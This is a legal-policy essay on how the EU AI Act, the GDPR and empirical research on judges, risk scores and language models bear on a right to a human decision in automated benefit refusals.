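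Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". An office can take its decisions out of Article 22 of the GDPR by having officials judge each case, but a high-risk system would remain high-risk. For a drafter, this is the most useful idea in the Act because it avoids the word "solely", which limits Article 22 to fully automated decisions.

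There is an exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do one of four limited jobs, which Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises. In a benefits office they might look like this:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting the post by type of form
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a decision letter
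- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as one official refusing far more claims than colleagues, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier decisions without proper human review
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's letters

The exemption for preparatory work is the most likely to cause disputes. If a language model gives the official a half-page summary of the woman's file that omits her discharge letter, she has in effect lost before the official starts. The European Commission's draft allows the exemption only for functions that are genuinely separable and do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of a case. A summary that officials rely on would probably fail that test. The draft also treats linked modules, including chains of AI agents, as one system if their joint output influences a decision, so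 a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts.

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation, health or behaviour, so a system that scores people on their predicted ineligibility will nearly always be high-risk.

The supplier judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the supplier's grounds from that entry, so outsiders can see which exemption the supplier claims but not why. Regulators can request the full assessment, and a public body would be wise to ask for it before signing a contract.

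An office can also become a supplier without intending to. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties. An office that told its caseworkers to paste claims into an ordinary chatbot and ask whether to pay them would probably take on those duties. The chatbot's developer would not have to help the office comply if the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The case is harder if a caseworker did this without permission, because the office never chose that purpose.

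### What the supplier must build in

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do but leaves the design to the supplier. The second column below gives possible designs for the benefits office.

| What an overseer must be able to do | A design that would help |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | A warning that the software has no data on why a form was late |
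| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | The official records a provisional view before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Next to a score of 0.82, the share of past claims with similar scores that were ineligible |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An official can grant the claim without a supervisor's approval |
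| Intervene or stop the system | A button that holds back all outgoing refusals while staff investigate a fault |

The requirement on automation bias is modest, because a supplier must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency but does not have to show that they resist it. Experiments would have to test whether awareness is enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires only as much human oversight as suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and suppliers may leave some measures to the office. It does not require a person to look at every claim. If the software issued 30,000 refusals a year while two trained supervisors watched a dashboard, rechecked 1,000 of the refusals and could halt the process, the office could reasonably argue that it complied with Article 14, although nobody had looked at the other 29,000 files. It would still have to comply with Article 22 of the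 GDPR. "Oversight" in the AI Act can mean supervising a system as well as judging a case, and only judging the case amounts to a human decision.

### What the office must do

Under Article 26, the office must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers part of the checklist for a real human decision, including competence. "Authority" should mean the power to change the result, and "support" could include enough time, though the Act doesn't mention workloads. Nothing requires the official to consider new evidence from the claimant or to review the case before the refusal takes effect.

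Article 4 sets a weaker rule for everyone who works with AI. Until 27 July 2026, organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, as the before-and-after list in *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

The office must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An office whose software recommends stopping benefits for late forms, but has no field for why a form was late, would struggle to show that its data are relevant to "good cause". If the office has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend use.

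The system's logs can matter a great deal to a claimant. The office must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but a benefits appeal can easily take longer. A careful office would keep them until the last possible appeal is over.

To look for bias, the office may need data that the GDPR normally restricts, such as claimants' ethnic origin. The amendment added Article 4a, which lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Article 4a does not require this testing.

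The office must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help officials make, decisions about them. That is more than the GDPR guarantees when an official is involved. But the Act gives claimants no right to insist that the office decide without the system.

As a public authority, the office must also register itself and its use of the system in the EU database before it starts using the system. It may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Its entry will include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Welfare advisers and journalists could therefore find out what the office uses without waiting for a claimant to sue. However, police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public can't see.

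### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system from Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The office has to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the groups of people likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
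5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the office will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure

The office sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, but does not need its approval. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, will provide a questionnaire. Since the amendment, the office may refer to or reuse parts of the data-protection impact assessment it prepared under the GDPR. This saves work, but the office could end up filling the new assessment with copied text about secure storage.

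The important question for claimants is how often the software wrongly refuses people. Article 27 requires an assessment of specific risks but does not explicitly require an error rate, so an office could state, without figures, that human oversight reduces the risk of wrong refusals. National guidance could improve the assessment by recommending that offices report the estimated error rate among refusals and how often officials overrule the software.

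Article 27 requires the office to describe its complaints procedure, which is the closest the article comes to an appeal. The description would be complete even if complaints went to another automated system, or to an official with no power to restore the benefit.

### Stricter rules for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing a feature such as their face with a database. An office that checks a claimant's face against their passport photograph is only verifying identity, which the Act does not treat as high-risk. If the office instead compared photographs of people working in shops with pictures of all its claimants, to look for undeclared jobs, it would be using remote biometric identification and would also need a law that permits this.

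Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the Act's strictest requirement for human judgment. It suits the task because two people can compare photographs independently, and one may notice what the other missed.

The two-person check has two limits. EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where that law considers it disproportionate, and authorities in these areas are the most likely to use remote biometric identification. The two people also confirm only an identity. They may correctly identify a woman behind a shop counter as a benefit claimant without knowing whether she was paid for the work or was minding the shop for a sister.

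Police also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a remote identification system. Article 5 has applied this rule to live identification in public places since February 2025, and Article 26 will extend it to searches of recorded footage from December 2027. Police will then have to request authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect in recorded footage, either in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are using it to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review.

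The word "solely" is as weak here as elsewhere, because officers who have a match and one other modest piece of evidence, such as a phone signal from the same district, can argue that they did not rely solely on the machine. The two-person check avoids this weakness because it applies however much other evidence there is.

### The right to an explanation

The office owes most of the duties so far without any claimant asking, but Article 86 gives individuals a right against it. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe this as the only right in the Act that belongs to affected people in the strict sense, in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The European Parliament added the right late in the negotiations, partly because of wording Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion.

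*Article 86*, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that the office took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects, or similarly significant ones, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stopping a disability benefit clearly has legal effects. A woman whose benefit the office stopped would not have to prove that it violated her rights, because the test is whether she considers the effects harmful.

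The Act is less clear about how much the AI system must have contributed to a decision. Its preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but Article 86 omits that word. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article as covering any use in the decision process that could by its nature materially influence the result. They do so mainly because the right would otherwise add almost nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR, especially since the SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to scores on which others strongly rely. Their argument is persuasive, though a court could give more weight to the preamble.

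The office must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. In the hospital case, if a scoring system had recommended stopping the benefit, the office might explain that the software compared the woman's record with past claims, that an official accepted its recommendation, and that a missed deadline was the main factor. If nobody had considered why the form was late, an honest explanation would show this, but Article 86 would not require anyone to consider the reason afterwards.

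The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, can restrict it. It applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A system that its supplier has validly exempted under Article 6(3) is not high-risk, so the right does not cover it either. But Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that an office using a high-risk system can't avoid the duty by claiming that it used the system only for preparation in a particular case, because then every office could exempt itself.

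People who don't know that an AI system was involved in a decision will not ask about it. The office's duty to notify them is meant to solve this, but they remain unaware if the office breaks it. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that an organisation should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if objective signs, including how common AI systems are in its sector, indicate that it used one. They would keep the requirement light, because it is difficult for an organisation to prove that it did not use a system.

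### Dun & Bradstreet and the GDPR's right to information

Article 15 of the GDPR already gave people a similar right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and a federal court agreed in 2019 that it had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the City of Vienna refused, although the company had told her nothing more. Strangely, the information it had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

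A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, even if the system is complex. If the company's calculation differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference.

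The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the hospital case, the office could tell the woman that her payments would have continued if her form had arrived by 1 March. That is clear and useful, but it covers only facts in the data. The office couldn't tell her how the system would have treated a hospital stay, because the system had no information about one. A good explanation would include this, because she needs to raise it in an appeal.

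The words "actually applied" matter even more for language models, because the reasons a model writes may not describe what produced the decision. The office may be able to show which documents and instructions the model received. If it sends the generated reasons as a complete explanation, the claimant can object that they are plausible but not necessarily true.

The ruling also helps when a supplier claims its method is a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An office buying software should therefore make sure the contract lets it hand over whatever a regulator or judge may need.

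| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | With certainty, only those made solely by automated processing | Those made on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if an official takes part |
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | Only AI for the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the office explains | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
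| Applies from | May 2018 | August 2026, but see below |

Neither right makes the other unnecessary. In the hospital case, the date-checking software would come under the GDPR but probably not the AI Act. If an official had accepted a score after a genuine review, Article 86 would be the more useful right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. This is probably true of fully automated refusals, but less true of public offices where officials sign every letter.

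### The dates after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to its preamble, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI, including the limits on live biometric identification | 2 February 2025 |
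| General date for everything the Act does not list separately | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27, for systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The Act's duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Users of older systems, meaning those put on the market or into service before the high-risk rules apply, come under the Act only if the design changes significantly after that date. This exemption has no fixed end for private firms, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

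The cut-off also applies to each model of system, not each purchase. If a supplier lawfully sold one copy before 2 December 2027, later copies share the grace period as long as the design stays the same. An office could therefore buy an unchanged product in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. Replacing the product's language model might end the grace period earlier, depending on how much the change affected the system's compliance or purpose.

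### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The amendment to the dates in Article 113 postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave Austrian consumers the same date before the amendment. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises readers to check the date of each rule instead of assuming that all of them were postponed.

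Finding a decision that Article 86 covers is harder. The right concerns the output of a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rule that makes those systems high-risk is in Article 6, which does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reasonably reply that Annex III already exists and that Article 86 simply uses it as a list. On that reading, the right would be usable now.

The transitional rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. It limits the application of "this Regulation", not just the postponed sections, and it covers organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them. Any high-risk system in use in December 2026 went into service before December 2027, so the rule, read literally, means that Article 86 does not yet bind the organisations using it.

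Courts seem more likely to read the transitional rule literally, because the legislature rewrote it in 2026 and expressly preserved only the bans in Article 5. A court could still read it more narrowly, since the rule's preamble is mostly about selling existing products without new certification, and an office can explain a decision without redesigning its software.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but claimants probably can't enforce it against a public body before 2 December 2027. They may have to wait until 2 August 2030 if the office uses an older system that has not changed significantly. The amending regulation does not address the question directly, and a court may decide otherwise. The duty to register a system's use in the EU database has the same problem, because Article 49 is also outside the postponed sections. The GDPR right is already fully available for the decisions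 it covers. An office that starts answering Article 86 requests now will lose little, since it will need the procedure anyway.

### Duties without a claim to a human decision

Once all these rules apply, the office will have to train its overseers, monitor its software, assess the risks, inform claimants and explain decisions. None of this entitles the woman to have a person decide her case. If she thinks the office has broken the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority supervises AI systems and has no duty to decide whether she had good cause. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether this complaint counts as a remedy. Each member state also decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, so the office might not be fined for a breach.

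There is still a serious argument that this is enough. Duties on the institution protect people who never complain, and fixing a fault in the software helps everyone it would have refused. In the earlier example, correcting the cause of half the office's 5,000 wrong refusals would help 2,500 people, while 4,000 appeals brought only about 670 wrong refusals to an official's attention. Claimants can also combine the Act with other law. If no official was really involved, Article 22 of the GDPR and its related safeguards apply. If one was, Article 86 provides the explanation needed to bring an ordinary appeal to a tribunal, where a person decides. On this view, a separate right to a human decision would mostly duplicate existing law.

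The argument depends on how good those ordinary appeals are, and the Act does nothing to improve them. Some are quick and let the reviewer reconsider everything. Others take months, check only whether the office followed the law, or leave the claimant without money in the meantime, which an explanation does not remedy. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. For that, people also need someone with the power to change the decision and a duty to consider the challenge.

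The Act also relies on overseers to catch the machine's errors. If they mostly approve its output, the office may meet every duty on training and authority and still give the claimant a machine's decision under an official's name. The GDPR's safeguards might not help, because the claimant would first have to show that no person had really judged the case.

The case for relying on the Act is strong for small changes to a payment, and in countries where benefits appeals are fast and cover the merits. It is weak for decisions that stop someone's only income, at least where payments do not continue during the appeal. For those decisions, a legislature could add a sentence after the right to an explanation: "The person may require an official who took no part in the decision, and who has the competence, training and authority to change it, to reconsider it on the merits."

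A national legislature would have to be careful where it put that sentence. The Act is meant to be uniform across the Union, and its preamble states that it prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A supplier could therefore challenge a national law that gave people a right to a human decision only when an office had used AI. It would be safer to put the right in the general law on benefits or administrative procedure and apply it to every serious refusal, whether an official, a scoring system or a date-checking program produced it. This would also cover the woman in the hospital case, whose payments were stopped by software that the AI Act probably does not regulate.

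## Testing whether a person would reduce error and bias

An official who reconsiders a claim can correct the machine's mistakes but can also change results that were right, and critics object that officials will do this too often. They add that a legal right would lock in human error and prejudice, because the law would still require a person after a machine had become better at the job.

Huq draws on American constitutional law. The US Supreme Court has said that fair procedure exists to reduce the risk of mistaken decisions, but it has not promised each person a correct one. The Constitution requires a process with an acceptable error rate across all cases. On that standard, people who care about accuracy should want whichever decision-maker makes fewer mistakes overall, and Huq expects this to be the machine for most tasks that either could do. He cites research on defendants accused of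 domestic violence, which estimated that the share of released defendants who reoffend could fall from 20 to 10 per cent if software chose whom to release. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to human judgment, which found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq's argument depends on a factual claim that may be true of only some kinds of decision. Most of the evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person can wait for trial at home. In some American courts, the judge may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers can therefore check the decision against what happened next, which they can rarely do with a benefits claim.

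### Judges and software in bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, did more than any other study to persuade people that machines would do better. They trained a program on past cases to predict which defendants would get into trouble after release, then simulated its decisions. According to *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the program could have cut crime, measured mostly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The program could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

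The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants arrested for minor offences and keep low-risk defendants facing serious charges in jail. A second program, which the researchers trained only to imitate the judges, did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

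Other research casts doubt on how individualised human decisions are. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, a rule using only two factors best explained the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participating judges. A later study of two British courts found the same pattern. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) nevertheless gives a good reason to let a person overrule the software: the data may contain a mistake or the case may be unusual. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a judge who follows a crude rule in ordinary cases can still notice when something is badly wrong.

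Comparing judges with software is harder than these figures suggest, because researchers see what defendants do only if a judge releases them. Suppose a judge and a program would each release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and agree on 600 of them. The judge also releases 100 people whom the program would have jailed, and 40 of them get into trouble. The program would have released a different 100, whom the judge jailed. Its choices were better than the judge's if fewer than 40 of those people would have got into trouble, and worse if more would have. The records don't show how many would have, and the judge may have jailed them because of something that the program had no data on, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

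Kleinberg and colleagues needed to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges might have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to test different assumptions.

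Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the same kind of variation to study judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States who could see a risk score and overrule it. They compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate, so a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient. On average, overruling the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

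The remaining 10 per cent did better than the score, in both accuracy and fairness. They overruled it about as often as the other judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at only 62 judges, and this explanation of the difference between judges is more tentative than the main result. The main result also depends on the researchers' estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. Without the random assignment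 of judges, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the score.

### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides contrary evidence. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and eight or so facts about their charges and record, then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers let the court see the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

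Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released. The researchers found that the judge is the better choice for anyone who thinks requiring bail needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. At the lower ratios they tested, neither was clearly better.

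These were interim data, but the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion about the effect of the advice. When the court had the score, 28 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new offence, compared with 27 per cent when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Griffin, Danser and colleagues think this is likely because the tool was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in this county, and because bail itself changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime there.

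Differences in the software and in the method of comparison help reconcile the Wisconsin result with the earlier studies. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a program trained on detailed data, while Dane County used a short points table. Angelova and colleagues compared the score and the judge at equal numbers of releases, so the two could differ only in whom they released. In Dane County, the tool was harsher than the judge. The 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that, in the 943 hearings where the judge had no recommendation, the tool would have required cash bail in 344 and the judge did so in 238. Part of the tool's disadvantage therefore came from its cut-off, which the county could have changed, and part from weak prediction, which it could not have changed as easily.

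A study of this kind can show only whether a particular system, with a particular cut-off, does better than the people who now do the job, not whether machines do better than people in general. A legislature would therefore be wrong to rely on Kleinberg's figures to reject a right to a human decision in benefits cases, or on the Wisconsin trial to adopt one.

### What happens when people check a machine's advice

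Courts have tended to assume that human discretion corrects an algorithm's errors. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes *Malenchik*, a 2010 case in which Indiana's Supreme Court accepted risk scores in sentencing because trial judges could decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court reasoned similarly in *Loomis*. This reasoning holds only if judges use that discretion well, so Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

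The usual worry is automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people may follow a computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility. Research on judges has found little sign of automation bias so far. In Dane County, the judge went against the tool in about a quarter of the hearings where the judge could see it. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing scores faded over time. In a Texas county, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that risk scores cut pretrial detention by 8.5 per cent, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

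Judges are a poor guide to what benefits officials will do, because judges are independent, meet the defendant and risk little by disagreeing with a score. A benefits official may have a queue of 200 refusals and a manager who counts disagreements. Albright studied bail hearings in which a tool's advice was available in some cases but not others, and found that lenient advice raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges, too, are influenced by blame, and could point to the advice if a released defendant went on to offend. In a benefits office, the same incentive could favour refusal, because an official who pays a claim with a high fraud score will have to explain the decision if the claim turns out to be false.

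People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice for bad reasons. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky, which introduced a risk tool partly to get more people released. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the number of releases did not rise.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most direct test of whether people correct a discriminatory system, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. They used the results to train systems that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" versions ignored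 gender and nationality, while the "generic" versions used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

In 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided without a system's grades, a second saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's grades. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They paid all participants according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

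| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No system | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair system | Neither favoured | Bias not reduced |
| Generic system | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The distinction matters little to an applicant who faces discrimination, because the advice still moved decisions against women. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

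The experiment is an imperfect model of public decisions. The participants never met the applicants, had no evidence to check, and were paid for picking good performers, so the generic system's use of gender may have looked like useful information. But an official who receives only a file and a score is in much the same position, and a warning that the system may be biased is evidently not enough for someone in that position.

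*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers a much wider range of tasks. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Most of these experiments were not about public administration, but the pattern fits Angelova's judges, most of whom did worse than the score when they overruled it.

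Better software may also make the people supervising it perform worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those working with a low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their own performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. If officials relax as software becomes more reliable, they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

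### Language models compared with judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the Dane County cases. They gave it the same facts that went into the points system and prompted it to act as a local judge. It chose needless cash bail more often than the real judge in every group they examined, and it made more mistakes overall.

That result is weak evidence about the models an agency could buy in 2026, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable. The researchers also gave the model a list of a dozen facts, while the judge had a hearing, so the test didn't measure a language model's ability to read a police report or a defendant's letter. The model also had to explain its decisions, and the result does show that a fluent explanation is no evidence of a good decision.

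In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 31 US federal judges. They gave the model an experiment that other researchers had run on the judges, based on an invented appeal in a war-crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges.

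Whether the judges or the model made the error depends on the legal question. On a question of precedent, the judges seem to have let an irrelevant fact influence them. If the question were whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing a deadline, the model might be wrong to ignore her circumstances. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related difficulty. Proving that a machine misled an official requires knowing what the official should have decided, which the parties in discrimination cases often dispute. Bail decisions can be checked against a later event, but a disputed claim can be checked only against other people's judgment. A test in a benefits office therefore has to use experienced officials or tribunal members who reach their own answer before they see the machine's.

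### Why no decision-maker can pass every fairness test

In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications based on its staff's past choices. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so. Returning the work to the same staff would have brought back the original discrimination. But an investigator could test the program for discrimination that had previously been spread over many separate decisions.

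Even with perfect records, a decision-maker can't be equally fair in every sense. Suppose software refuses benefits claims from two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people are ineligible, and in group B, 200 are. In both groups, the software catches 80 per cent of ineligible claimants, and 80 per cent of its refusals are correct. It still wrongly refuses 20 per cent of eligible people in group A (100 of 500), compared with 5 per cent in group B (40 of 800).

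| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 500 | 200 |
| Eligible | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly refused | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of eligible people refused | 20% | 5% |

Refusals are equally likely to be right in both groups, yet an eligible person in group A is four times as likely to be refused. The office could cut the risk of wrongful refusal for eligible people in group A to 5 per cent while still refusing 400 ineligible people there. Only 25 of its 425 refusals in group A would then be wrong, so about 94 per cent would be right, compared with 80 per cent in group B. The office would therefore be demanding stronger evidence before refusing someone in group A.

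The conflict arises because the groups have different proportions of ineligible people. The share of eligible people whom the office refuses equals the ratio of ineligible to eligible people, times the ratio of wrong to right refusals, times the share of ineligible people it refuses. For group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. If the ratio of ineligible to eligible people differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the decisions are perfect.

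An official faces the same conflict, because the calculation does not depend on software. Huq concludes that returning to human decisions would not solve it and would produce the same uneven distribution with more mistakes. He is right about the arithmetic, but whether people make more mistakes again depends on the particular system and its alternatives. The figures for each group may also be wrong. If the office has investigated group A more often in the past, it will have found more ineligible people there, just as police record more crime where they patrol more. An official who knows this can discount the records, but discretion can also add bias, as it did with the Kentucky judges.

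Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn about claims that a tool is fair. A review of 11 studies found that bail tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three of the studies reported worse results for defendants of colour. The studies mostly used the measure in the second-last row of the table, and the measure in the last row might have given a different answer. A public body should publish both figures and say which it has chosen to equalise, because a reviewer who sees one claim at a time cannot notice or resolve a conflict between groups.

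### One mistake repeated, or many different ones

Cen and Raghavan's worry that one system may refuse the same people everywhere also applies within a single office. Suppose 2,000 eligible claimants a year are paid every four weeks, so that two payslips sometimes fall in one month, and the software counts this as too much income. It refuses all 2,000, and refuses them again if they reapply. If officials made the same mistake 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they would refuse 600 people. If those 600 reapplied to a different official, 180 would be refused again.

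The machine could have a lower error rate overall and still be much worse for these claimants, who have no alternative. That possibility is a better argument for a human decision than the claim that people are more accurate in general. The argument depends on the reviewer being able to look at the payslips, since one who sees only "income above limit" will repeat the error. A second language model may not help if it resembles the first and misreads the payslips in the same way.

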